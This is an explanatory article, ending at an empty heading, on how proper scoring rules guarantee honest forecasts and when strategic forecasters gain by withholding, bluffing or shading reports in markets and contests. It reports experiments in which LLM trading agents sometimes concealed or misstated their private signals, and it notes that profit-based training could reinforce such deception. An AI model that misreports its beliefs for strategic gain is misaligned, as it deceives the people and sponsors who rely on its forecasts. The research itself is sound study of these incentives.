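# When Proper Scoring Rules Stop Being Truthful for Strategic AI Forecasters

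## What a proper scoring rule guarantees, and on what assumptions

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecaster on the probabilities it reported and the outcome that occurred. Weather services, economists and prediction platforms use scoring rules to compare forecasters and sometimes to pay them, and AI developers use them to train and test language models that forecast world events. The rules in common use are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster maximizes its expected score only by reporting exactly the probabilities it believes. The short algebraic proof of this guarantee assumes that the forecaster reports once, cannot influence the event, has no other stake in the report and makes no deals with other forecasters. When one of these assumptions fails, a strategic forecaster, human or artificial, may gain by misreporting.

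### Proper and strictly proper rules

The simplest way to pay for a forecast is to pay an amount equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example in which this rule rewards exaggeration. A weather forecaster believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If she reports these probabilities, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims that sunshine is certain, her expected payment rises to 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

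Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition of a proper scoring rule. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. S(p; q) is the expected score of a report p when the outcome follows the distribution q. A rule is proper if S(q; q) ≥ S(p; q) for every belief q and every report p, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. The zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome with the highest reported probability occurs and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 whether they report 0.7, 0.51 or 0.99, so they have no incentive to report their actual belief.

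### The Brier and log scores

For a yes/no event, the Brier penalty is the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Its negative is a strictly proper score. Suppose that a forecaster believes the event has probability 0.7 and reports p. With probability 0.7 the penalty is (1 − p)², and with probability 0.3 it is p². The expected penalty is

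0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = p² − 1.4p + 0.7 = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term vanishes only at p = 0.7, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty, 0.21. A report of 0.9 raises it to 0.25 and a report of 1 raises it to 0.30. For a general belief q the same steps give (p − q)² + q(1 − q): a cost of lying, plus a remainder that no report can remove. Because the cost of lying is a square, small lies are cheap. Shading the report from 0.7 to 0.75 costs only 0.0025, which a modest benefit from elsewhere can easily outweigh. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles the penalty and leaves the incentive as it was.)

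The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p). Its slope, 0.7/p − 0.3/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.7, where the expected score peaks at −0.611. The log score punishes overconfidence far more than the Brier penalty does. A report of 0.9 lowers the expected score to −0.765, a report of 0.99 lowers it to −1.389, and a report of 1 lowers it to minus infinity, because the forecaster has given zero probability to an outcome it thinks has a 30% chance.

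### The convex function behind every proper rule

Both calculations are instances of a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1971 and that Gneiting and Raftery proved in a rigorous and more general form. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is q. Apart from technical conditions on infinite scores, a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward everywhere, and the scores come from G in this way:

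S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens,

S(p, 0) = G(p) − pG′(p) if it does not.

In Neyman's geometric interpretation, the tangent to G at the reported probability p gives the score for each outcome. Its height at 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at 0 is the score if it does not. A forecaster that believes q and reports p expects a weighted average of the two, which is the tangent's height at q. Because G is strictly convex, it lies above the tangent everywhere except at p, so the forecaster's expected score is highest only when it reports q. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). The tangent at 0.9 has slope 0.8 and touches the curve at a height of −0.09. At 0.7 the tangent's height is −0.25, as in the calculation above, while the curve's height is −0.21. The gap of 0.04 is the expected loss from reporting 0.9 when the forecaster believes 0.7. Mathematicians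 call this gap the Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it is the squared distance between belief and report, and for the log score it is the relative entropy, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another.

The converse of the theorem also holds. Under any strictly proper rule, the expected score for a fixed report is a straight line in q. An honest forecaster's expected score at each q is the highest value among these lines, so it is convex in q, because the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex.

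There are therefore as many strictly proper rules as there are strictly convex functions G, and they differ in how sharply G curves at each probability. A small misreport reduces the expected score most where G curves most sharply. For the Brier score, the curvature is the same everywhere. For the log score, it is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so it is very high near 0 and 1, which suits a user who cares about the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

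### Predictable events pay better

An honest forecaster's expected score still varies from question to question, because the remainder q(1 − q) in the Brier calculation depends on the event. The log score has a similar term.

| Honest belief | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | −0.056 |

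An honest forecaster of coin tosses will therefore score worse than a mediocre forecaster of sunrises. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores on different sets of questions reflect both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the events were.

This slope is often desirable because it rewards research. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and can do some reading that will move its belief to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The reading cuts its expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.09. But a forecaster would gain the same 0.16 if it learned nothing and instead pushed the event's probability to 0.9, then honestly reported 0.9. No strictly proper rule removes the slope, because giving every honest forecaster the same expected score would require a flat G, and a flat function is not strictly convex. The slope has no effect on the report as long as the forecaster cannot influence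 the event.

### Market scoring rules

A scoring rule draws out one forecaster's belief. To combine the information of many forecasters, Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, uses a market scoring rule. This is an automated market maker, a program that displays a current forecast and lets anyone replace it. When the outcome becomes known, each trader receives the score of its new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced, and owes money if the difference is negative.

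The intermediate scores cancel along the chain. If the displayed forecast starts at p₀ and ends at p_T, the sponsor pays only for the total improvement, S(p_T) − S(p₀), however many people traded in between. In the popular logarithmic version, the score is b ln p, where b sets the size of the stakes. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) gives the sponsor's worst possible loss as b ln n for an event with n outcomes. This figure applies to a market that opens with equal probabilities.

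If b = $100 and the forecast for a yes/no event opens at 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most $69.31. A trader who believes the probability is 0.7 and moves the forecast there gains 100 ln(0.7/0.5) = $33.65 if the event happens and loses $51.08 if it does not, for an expected profit of $8.23. This expected profit is b times the relative entropy between the trader's belief and the old forecast. If the trader had moved the forecast to 0.9 instead, the possible gain would have been $58.78 and the possible loss $160.94, for an expected loss of $7.14. If a second trader moves the forecast from 0.7 to 0.8 after the first trader's move to 0.7, and the event happens, the second trader gains $13.35. The sponsor then pays the two traders $47.00 in total, the same as for a single move from 0.5 to 0.8.

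The subsidy gives people a reason to trade. Chen and colleagues explain that rational, risk-neutral traders who start from the same prior will not trade with one another in an unsubsidized market, because an offer to bet is a sign that the other side knows something. With a market scoring rule, even a lone trader with new information expects a profit.

If a trader reports only once, the market rewards honesty just as the underlying scoring rule does. The payment is S(new) − S(old), and the trader can't change S(old), so the trader maximizes the payment by maximizing the new forecast's score. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) states formally that if every trader arrives only once, reporting one's true belief, given everything one has observed, is a strictly dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do.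 Chen and colleagues describe market scoring rules as *myopically* incentive compatible, which means that honest reporting is the best strategy for traders who consider only the payoff of the current report and ignore its effect on later payoffs. A trader who plans to come back may have reason to consider those later payoffs too.

### The assumptions

For a yes/no event, the expected score is q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0). If q stays fixed whatever p the forecaster chooses, honest reporting (p = q) maximizes this expression. Six conditions must hold for the expression to be what the forecaster is maximizing.

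- The forecaster makes a single report. If it will report again, the first report can change what the later ones earn.
- The forecaster's payoff is linear in the score, so that each extra point is worth the same. A risk-averse forecaster, who would accept a lower average for a steadier payoff, hedges by moving its report away from 0 and 1, and Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, accordingly limit the traditional use of proper scoring rules to forecasters who maximize expected value. Someone who knows the forecaster's utility function can undo the bias by applying the inverse of that function to the score.
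- The forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that earlier work on these rules took this for granted. If publishing the forecast moves the event, q becomes a function of p, and the algebra above no longer applies.
- The forecaster has no other stake in the report or the event. Hanson's version of the condition is that money must be worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens. A farmer for whom a dollar is worth twice as much in a drought, and who believes a drought has probability 0.3, maximizes 0.6·S(p, 1) + 0.7·S(p, 0) and reports about 0.46.
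- Forecasters make no side agreements. Each one maximizes its own score, and no group coordinates its reports and divides the proceeds.
- The forecaster really does maximize expected score. For a person this is an assumption about motives. For a trained model it is an assumption about what the training produced.

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster has a belief for its report to match. Oesterheld and colleagues say they assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to an AI model. Someone who doubts this can still ask how far the model's report is from the best forecast that its evidence supports.

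### Scores as rewards and benchmarks for AI forecasters

Developers already train language models on a proper score before they train them to forecast. Models learn to predict text by minimizing cross-entropy loss, which, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, is the log score with its sign reversed. By 2026 developers were also using proper scores as rewards in reinforcement learning on questions about real events that have since resolved. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) surveys this practice. The training environment in *FutureWorld* (2026) gives an agent the negative Brier penalty once a question resolves, or −1, the worst possible score, if the agent fails to state a valid probability.

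The same scores are used to compare forecasters. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its headline metric is a rescaled Brier score on which, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, always forecasting 50% earns a score of 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found that in a separate contest on the platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters outscored the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant.

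The report that earns the highest expected score can be derived from the scoring rule, but a trained model may not give that report even when all the other assumptions hold, so its behavior has to be tested. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches dated news articles before it forecasts, with the negative Brier penalty as its main reward. They split the agent's expected shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the loss from failing to find evidence that was available at the time of the forecast. The reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability other than the one justified by the evidence the agent found. Strict properness bears directly on the reporting gap, because the justified probability earns the highest expected score for given evidence. A poor score may come entirely from the information gap, so it is not enough to show misreporting.

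Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether rules with the same honest optimum produce the same forecaster. They trained copies of one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 resolved yes/no questions, changing only the reward, using the Brier score, the log score or one of three other strictly proper rules. On 965 new questions, the average Brier penalty fell from 0.186 for the untrained model to 0.165 for both the Brier-trained and the log-trained model, but only to 0.173 for the model trained on a rule called Beta(8,8). Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, differed more. The average mismatch was 0.110 before training, 0.043 after training on the log score, 0.057 after the Brier score and 0.095 after Beta(8,8). The convex function for Beta(8,8) may explain this, because nearly all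 its curvature is around 0.5, so a model that says 0.15 where it should say 0.05 loses almost nothing. Many of the right answers were low, since fewer than three in ten events in this data happened. Each rule had only one training run, and some models wrote about seven times as much text as others during training, so small differences between the rules are weak evidence. The larger calibration gap fits what the curvature would predict, though it too comes from one run per rule.

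## Trading more than once: withholding and bluffing in automated markets

Under a market scoring rule, a trader that can report only once does best by being honest, but one that can report again can also profit by later correcting other traders' errors. Revealing its information early lets the others avoid those errors, so it may gain by withholding, which means delaying the use of private information to profit from it later. It may also gain by bluffing, which means reporting against its information to mislead others and profit from their errors.

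### The three-round game

The smallest market in which this can happen has two traders and three turns. Alice and Bob each hold a private signal about a yes/no event, and both know how likely every combination of signals and outcomes is. Alice may change the forecast, then Bob may, then Alice may again, and the market closes.

Bob has only one turn, so he reports his honest belief, given his own signal and whatever he infers from Alice's first move. On her last turn Alice has no later profit to protect, so she also reports honestly, using her own signal and what she has learned from Bob. If she can infer Bob's signal from his report, the market closes at the forecast that combines both signals, whatever her first move was. The intermediate scores cancel when the two traders' profits are added, so their expected total profit is also the same. Alice's first move then affects only how they divide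 that total, and her best first move is the one that leaves the least for Bob.

### Two coins: waiting pays

Suppose the event is "both of two fair coins land heads", and Alice sees one coin and Bob the other. The forecast opens at 0.25. Scores use base-2 logarithms, so a trader who doubles the probability of the outcome that occurs earns one bit.

Suppose Alice reports honestly. If she has heads, she moves the forecast from 0.25 to 0.5 and gains 1 bit or loses 0.585 bits with equal probability, for an average gain of 0.208 bits. If she has tails, she moves the forecast to 0 and gains log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits for certain. Her average over the two cases is 0.311 bits. Bob, who reports next, gains 1 bit if Alice had heads, because his coin then determines the outcome. He gains nothing if she had tails, because the forecast is already correct, so he averages 0.5 bits.

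If Alice leaves the forecast at 0.25 on her first turn, the roles are reversed. Bob averages 0.311 bits, and Alice averages 0.5 bits on her last turn.

Alice could do even better by lying if Bob trusted her. Suppose her coin is tails, but she moves the forecast to 0.5 as if it were heads and loses 0.585 bits. If Bob has heads, he concludes the event is certain and moves the forecast to 1. Alice knows the event is impossible, so she moves the forecast to 0 and gains an unlimited amount under the log score for the correction. Bob therefore cannot assume her report is honest. Honest reporting by Alice and trust by Bob are not an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

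Chen and colleagues analyzed a version of this game in which Alice can either report honestly on her first turn or act as if she had heads whatever her coin shows. With fair coins, she reports honestly with probability 2/3 in equilibrium. If Bob has heads and Alice appears to have heads too, he forecasts 0.75 instead of 1, which makes honesty and bluffing equally profitable for Alice.

| Alice's first turn | Alice's expected profit (bits) | Bob's expected profit (bits) |
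|---|---|---|
| Honest report, which Bob trusts | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Mixture of honesty and bluffing | 0.415 | 0.396 |
| No trade | 0.500 | 0.311 |

Alice would rather wait than bluff, but the two options do not include waiting. In 2013 Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, let Alice choose any first report. They proved that when the two signals are independent of each other, she leaves the forecast at the prior probability in every equilibrium. Their proof assumes that each signal always matters, which is not quite true of the coins, since Alice's coin is irrelevant if Bob's is tails. Their construction still gives an equilibrium here. Suppose that a Bob with heads responds to a first report r with 3r/(1 + 2r). Alice's expected profit over both turns is then

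½ log₂[(16/9)(1 + 2r)(1 − r)],

whichever way her coin landed. This is highest at r = 0.25, the opening forecast, where it equals 0.5 bits. Bob's response to 0.25 is 0.5, which is the correct belief for someone who has heads and has learned nothing from Alice.

Gao and colleagues also use a consistency condition that limits what bluffing can achieve. In equilibrium, when Alice reports r, the event must have probability r given that report and her known strategy. Otherwise Bob could profit by correcting the forecast without using his own signal. The bluffing strategy above violates the condition, because after an apparent heads the forecast is 0.5 but the true chance is 0.375. An equilibrium bluff in the unrestricted game can therefore make Alice's report less informative, but it cannot make Bob wrong on average.

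### Two readings of the same state: going first pays

In a second example, Alice and Bob each get a signal about the same hidden state, which is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Each signal is right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent. The forecast opens at 0.5.

If Alice reports honestly on her first turn, she moves the forecast to 0.8 or 0.2 and expects a profit of 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.278 bits. With probability 0.68, the second trader's signal agrees with hers, and the forecast moves only from 0.8 to 0.94 (or from 0.2 to 0.06). With probability 0.32, the signals conflict and the forecast returns to 0.5. The second trader's average profit is 0.182 bits, so waiting to trade second would reduce Alice's expected profit by about a third.

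Bluffing would reduce her expected score more. Suppose Alice's signal is "yes" and she moves the forecast to 0.2 instead of 0.8. This lowers her expected first-turn score by 1.2 bits. If Bob believes her, he leaves the forecast at 0.5 when the two signals together justify 0.94, or at 0.06 when they justify 0.5. Correcting the forecast earns Alice 0.81 bits on average, so the bluff loses 0.39 bits overall. Bob's own signal usually leads him to move the forecast back toward the truth, which limits the error she can exploit.

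### Substitutes and complements

The two coins are complements, because each is worth more to a trader who already knows the other. The two readings are substitutes, because they partly repeat each other. Chen and colleagues measure this with a complementarity coefficient, which is the sum of what each trader would earn by going first, divided by what the two can earn together. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. For the coins it is (0.311 + 0.311)/0.811 = 0.77, and for the readings it is (0.278 + 0.278)/0.461 = 1.21.

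The kind of independence between the signals determines which case applies. Let B be Bob's signal, E the outcome and R Alice's first report, and suppose that R satisfies the consistency condition. Under the log score, Bob's expected profit is

H(B | R) − H(B | R, E),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about B once the quantities after the bar are known.

- Suppose that the signals are independent given the outcome, like the two readings. Once E is known, Alice's report says nothing more about Bob's signal, so she cannot change the second term. The first term is smallest when her report tells as much as possible about Bob's signal. She therefore reveals everything.
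- Suppose that the signals are unconditionally independent, like the two coins. Alice's report then says nothing about Bob's signal on its own, so she cannot change the first term. The second term is largest when her report adds nothing to the outcome. She therefore reveals nothing.

Chen and colleagues give a practical example of each. When customers each notice whether their own purchase broke in the first month, their signals are independent given the quality of the batch. That quality is already fixed, and each customer sees noisy evidence of it. When voters each know their own vote, their signals are arguably unconditionally independent, and the votes together determine the election.

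The results extend to markets with any finite number of traders and turns. Chen and colleagues prove that truthful betting, which means moving the forecast to one's honest belief at the first opportunity, is the unique equilibrium if the signals are independent given the outcome. If the signals are unconditionally independent and at least one trader has more than one turn, truthful betting is not an equilibrium. Both results exclude cases where a signal carries no information. If the signals are unconditionally independent and there is no fixed last turn, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

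Gao and colleagues describe what traders with independent signals do instead. Each trader waits until the one due to finish just before it has taken its last turn. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol trade in that order, twice. Alice may reveal her signal on either turn. Bob does nothing until Alice has taken her last turn, and Carol does nothing until Bob has taken his. The closing forecast still includes all three signals, but the delay is a serious loss if the sponsor needs the forecast before the market closes. If the traders could also choose when to trade, Gao and colleagues expect them to crowd into the final turns.

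Many real signals fit neither kind of independence, as when two analysts share some sources but also have their own. For a three-round game in which Alice's signal has two possible values, Gao and colleagues show that any equilibrium must have her reveal everything, reveal nothing, or mix a vague report with an honest one. They also give an example of such signals with a truthful equilibrium. According to Anunrojwong and colleagues, Chen and Waggoner generalized the distinction to other scoring rules by defining informational substitutes, for which the first trader always reports truthfully, and informational complements, for which the first trader withholds everything. Whether two signals are substitutes can depend on the scoring rule as well as on the signals.

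In cases between these extremes, Alice reveals part of what she knows. Anunrojwong and colleagues show that her problem is a case of Bayesian persuasion, a standard model in which a sender tries to influence a receiver's decision by committing in advance to a disclosure policy that the receiver knows. They prove that Alice's best policy with commitment is also part of an approximate equilibrium of the ordinary market, where she makes no commitment. They also give efficient methods for computing the policy in special cases, such as when Alice has only a few possible signals and the scoring rule is smooth enough.

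### Separable securities

Traders who delay revealing their information don't necessarily keep the price wrong forever. In 2012 Michael Ostrovsky studied when the price in a market that continues indefinitely must converge to the value justified by all the traders' information combined. He found that this depends on the security, the contract whose payoff the traders are forecasting.

The difficult case is a security whose price can get stuck. Suppose it pays 1 if two fair coins land differently and 0 if they match, and Alice and Bob each see one coin. Whatever their own coin shows, each gives a probability of 0.5 that the coins differ, so neither has any reason to move the forecast from 0.5, although together they know the answer. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gives a general definition in which a security is non-separable if, for some prior, every trader in every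 possible state expects it to have the same value v, even though its true value differs from v in some of those states. Otherwise it is separable.

Ostrovsky also found an equivalent test that works like a vote. A security is separable if, for every price v, each trader can assign a number to each of its possible signals so that the numbers add up to a positive total whenever the security is worth more than v and a negative total whenever it is worth less. For a security that pays if at least two of three signals are "yes", and any v between 0 and 1, a "yes" can count as +1 and a "no" as −1. For the security on differing coins, no such numbers exist at v = 0.5. The totals for heads–tails and tails–heads would both have to be positive, and those for heads–heads and tails–tails negative. But both pairs use the same four numbers, so the two totals in each pair add up to the same sum, which cannot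 be both positive and negative.

Under Ostrovsky's theorem, as Galanis states it, a separable security's price converges to its true value in every Nash equilibrium, for any prior, any strictly proper scoring rule and any opening price. The theorem applies to traders who plan ahead. If the price settled at a wrong value, at least one trader could profit by trading on their information, so withholding it forever cannot be optimal. A security that pays in exactly one state, such as the one on two heads, is always separable. The theorem sets no deadline for convergence, so it is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result that full revelation can take more than any finite number of trades. It also does not prove that an equilibrium exists, which Gao and colleagues noted in 2013 was an open question.

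### Discounting later trades

To discourage waiting, the sponsor can make later trades pay less. Chen and colleagues propose a discounted market scoring rule, which multiplies each trader's gain or loss by a factor that shrinks as the market goes on. In the version they analyze, two traders alternate, and the factor is multiplied by δ, a number between 0 and 1, after each pair of trades.

In the two-coin game, waiting then earns Alice 0.5δ bits, which is less than the 0.311 bits from an honest first report when δ is below 0.62. Honesty is still not an equilibrium, because if Bob trusted her completely, Alice could bluff with tails and earn an unlimited amount on her last turn, even after discounting by δ.

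Chen and colleagues accept that some bluffing may survive and prove a weaker guarantee. Let Dₙ be the expected relative entropy between the forecast after n trades and the forecast that both signals justify, and let C be the lowest complementarity coefficient that can arise during play. With independent signals, in every equilibrium,

Dₙ ≤ D₀ · δ^(kn), where k = −ln(1 + C)/(4 ln C).

Since C is below 1, k is positive and the bound shrinks exponentially. If C = 0.5, k is about 0.146, and the bound halves roughly every 7 trades when δ = 0.5 and every 45 when δ = 0.9.

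But discounting also shrinks the stakes. In this example, by the time the bound has halved, a trade earns only about 9% of what it would have earned at the start, whatever δ the sponsor chose. Late in the market, a trader therefore has little reason to look for new information or to report it. Discounting suits markets in which traders already hold their information at the opening, as they do in the model, much better than it suits a year-long market on an election.

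### Paying more for honesty

A sponsor can remove the motive to wait by scoring each forecaster separately. Each one reports once, in private, and receives the score of its report minus the score of the opening forecast. No forecaster can affect what another knows, so honesty is the best strategy for each, as long as they do not collude. But the sponsor may have to pay every forecaster for the full improvement over the opening forecast. In the earlier example of a logarithmic market with b = $100, scoring ten forecasters separately raises the worst possible loss from $69.31 to $693.15.

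The sponsor also has to combine the reports, which requires knowing how the signals relate. In the example of the differing coins, even that knowledge is not enough, because both honest reports are 0.5. The sponsor could instead ask for the signals themselves, compute the joint forecast, and pay every participant the full improvement in the joint forecast's score. Honesty is an equilibrium under this scheme, since each participant gains only when the joint forecast improves. But the sponsor's worst-case loss again grows with the number of participants, and people who know nothing have a reason to join.

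A cheaper rule is to allow each trader one trade in the ordinary market. This keeps the loss at $69.31, but the sponsor must assign the trading order and stop traders from returning under another name. If traders can choose their place in the order, they again have a reason to wait. Chen and colleagues analyze a game in which each player trades once and Alice decides who goes first. In the equilibria they describe, she goes first when the players' signals are independent given the outcome and has Bob go first when the signals are unconditionally independent.

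### A laboratory test with people

In 2010, Jian and Sami tested the theory in laboratory markets with human traders. They varied whether the traders' information was conditionally or unconditionally independent, and whether they traded in an order everyone knew in advance. According to Gao and colleagues, the traders behaved as Chen and colleagues had predicted when the order was fixed and known. Gao and colleagues think the results suggest that traders' behavior depends heavily on whether they reason about what the others know. A known order makes that reasoning easier, since traders can tell who will still be able to respond to their reports.

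### AI agents in a logarithmic market

Traders in the three-round game have a reason to misreport because it can protect their profit from a later trade. The same reason applies to AI agents that trade repeatedly in a market, but not to a language model that a developer scores on a single forecast per question. Galanis tested whether language models that trade repeatedly can combine their private information, and whether they conceal it from one another.

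Each market had three AI traders and an automated market maker that used the log score. The traders took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each one traded once, twice or three times. They traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a threshold, which depended on three signals, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Galanis used four combinations of signals and payoff rules, which he calls structures. All four securities are separable.

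| Structure | What each trader sees | The event happens if | Actual signals | Forecasts of honest, fully rational traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | One signal | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | One signal | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very Hard | The other two traders' signals | Exactly two are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

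The Very Hard structure is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. The first trader sees that the other two traders' signals are "yes" and reports 0.5. It would have reported 0 if both had been "no", so everyone learns that at least one of them is "yes". The second trader also reports 0.5. Given the first report, it would have reported 0 or 1 if the third signal had been "no", so the third trader can infer that its own signal is "yes". The third trader also sees that the other two signals are "yes", so it moves the forecast to 0. It gets the information it needs from the second report, even though that report leaves the displayed forecast at 0.5.

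The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets. Galanis used eight models, from the small open-weight gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and arranged them in twelve teams. He also varied the opening price, whether traders could post public comments, and whether he prompted them to maximize profit in the current round or over all rounds. In the median market, the final probability on the right answer was close to 1 in the Easy and Medium structures, 0.73 in the Hard one and 0.5 in the Very Hard one. The averages were much lower because a minority of markets ended with a probability close to 1 on the wrong answer.

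The third trader in each market made an average profit of about £20, while the first and second lost about £58 and £100. Even honest traders who reasoned perfectly would have earned most in the third position, because the third trader sees everything the others have revealed. A profit from going last is therefore not a sign of deliberate withholding.

### Did the agents plan to bluff?

Prompting traders to plan ahead, by telling them to maximize their total profit over all rounds and to consider how a trade would affect the others' beliefs, had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final price. This is little evidence about withholding, because in theory even perfectly strategic traders reveal everything by their last turn, which would leave the final price just as accurate. In the three-round markets, each agent traded only once and had no reason to withhold. Withholding would be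 easiest to see in the early prices of longer markets, but Galanis's tests of concealment use the agents' messages. Galanis also calculates that the experiment could have detected a large average effect on accuracy but not a small one, and that it had too little power to support any conclusion about the typical market in the Hard structure.

In each round, the agents wrote a private justification that only their future selves could read, and in half of the treatments they also wrote a public comment. Galanis reports "information hoarding" in 99% of markets with comments, but he measures hoarding by the difference in length between the two texts. Private justifications averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40. By this measure, an agent that explained its reasoning at length in private and honestly announced its signal in one public sentence would count as hoarding.

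A second measure tracks deception more directly. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public comment truthfully disclosed the trader's signal, avoided disclosing it, or stated the opposite. The prompt to plan ahead had no detectable effect on this measure either. In a second wave of 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents about the results of the first, and the odds that a comment fell into a more deceptive category were more than twice as high. He had told them that public comments had not affected accuracy, so the agents may simply have seen less point in being informative.

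The best evidence on whether agents plan ahead is the timing of their disclosures. Agents disclosed their signals more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which are the three possible lengths of a market. In the nine-round markets, the odds of a more deceptive comment were about 46% lower in round 6 than in round 1, although the trader in round 6 would trade again in round 9 and so had reason to stay silent if it was protecting its information for later profit. The first and second traders were not significantly more open on their own last turns. Galanis takes both patterns as evidence against backward induction, which means planning from the last move back to the first. The second pattern is weaker evidence, because a trader on its last turn neither gains nor loses by disclosing its signal. The third trader always trades in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the first pattern may also reflect that trader's position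 instead of the round numbers.

These agents sometimes concealed or misstated their signals, but Galanis found no sign that they did so as part of a plan to profit later. He notes that the experiment does not show whether they were unable to carry out such a plan or did not try. The theory also concerns misleading trades, not misleading comments. Nobody had trained these agents on their market profits, either. Training on total profit over many rounds could reinforce withholding or bluffing wherever it raised profit, even in a model that could not work out the strategy when prompted.

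### Newer models

In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares the share of these markets that ended within 0.1 of the true value with the results for the four January teams that scored highest on a general index of model capability.

| Structure | Four most capable teams, January | Newer models, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
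| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models did better in the three easier structures but not in the Very Hard one. There, the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30.3% across all twelve January teams to 10.4% for the newer models, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. The newer models made fewer confident errors but usually failed to infer the missing signal from the other traders' reports. Stronger models released since April may do better.

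Better inference would not necessarily make traders in these markets more honest. A bluff works only on a trader who draws conclusions from others' trades. In the two-coin game, if Bob ignored Alice's first move, she would gain nothing by faking heads. Agents that learn to read one another's trades will combine their information better, but they will also have a reason to mislead one another.

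## Contests, rankings and scores pooled over many forecasts

A forecaster that reports once and never trades again has no later profit to protect, but it may still misreport if it is competing for a prize or a leaderboard place instead of earning the score itself. A proper score keeps its guarantee when an organizer multiplies it by a positive constant or adds an amount the forecaster cannot influence. Ranking, by contrast, ignores the winner's margin, so an extra point may decide the prize or change nothing.

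### One event, one prize

Suppose Alice and Bob each forecast one event. Whoever has the lower Brier penalty wins a prize, and a coin toss settles ties. Bob reports a probability of 0.7, which is also what Alice believes. If she reports 0.7, they tie and she wins half the time. If she reports 0.71, she wins whenever the event happens, which she expects 70% of the time. Misreporting raises her expected Brier penalty by only 0.0001. A report of 1 would win in the same cases, so the prize gives her no reason to stop at 0.71.

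In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and the other believes 0.9. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event fails to happen, which she expects 20% of the time. If she instead reports slightly more than 0.9, she wins whenever it happens, which she expects 80% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly best. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, so some of a forecaster's infinitely many possible reports must do equally well.

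If both forecasters reason this way, their reports can become useless as probabilities. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) works out the equilibrium when one forecaster knows the event's true probability and the other knows only that both outcomes are equally likely on average. If the true probability is 0.3, the informed forecaster reports 0 and the other reports 0 or 1 at random. The informed forecaster wins 60% of the time.

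### Forecasters who care about both score and rank

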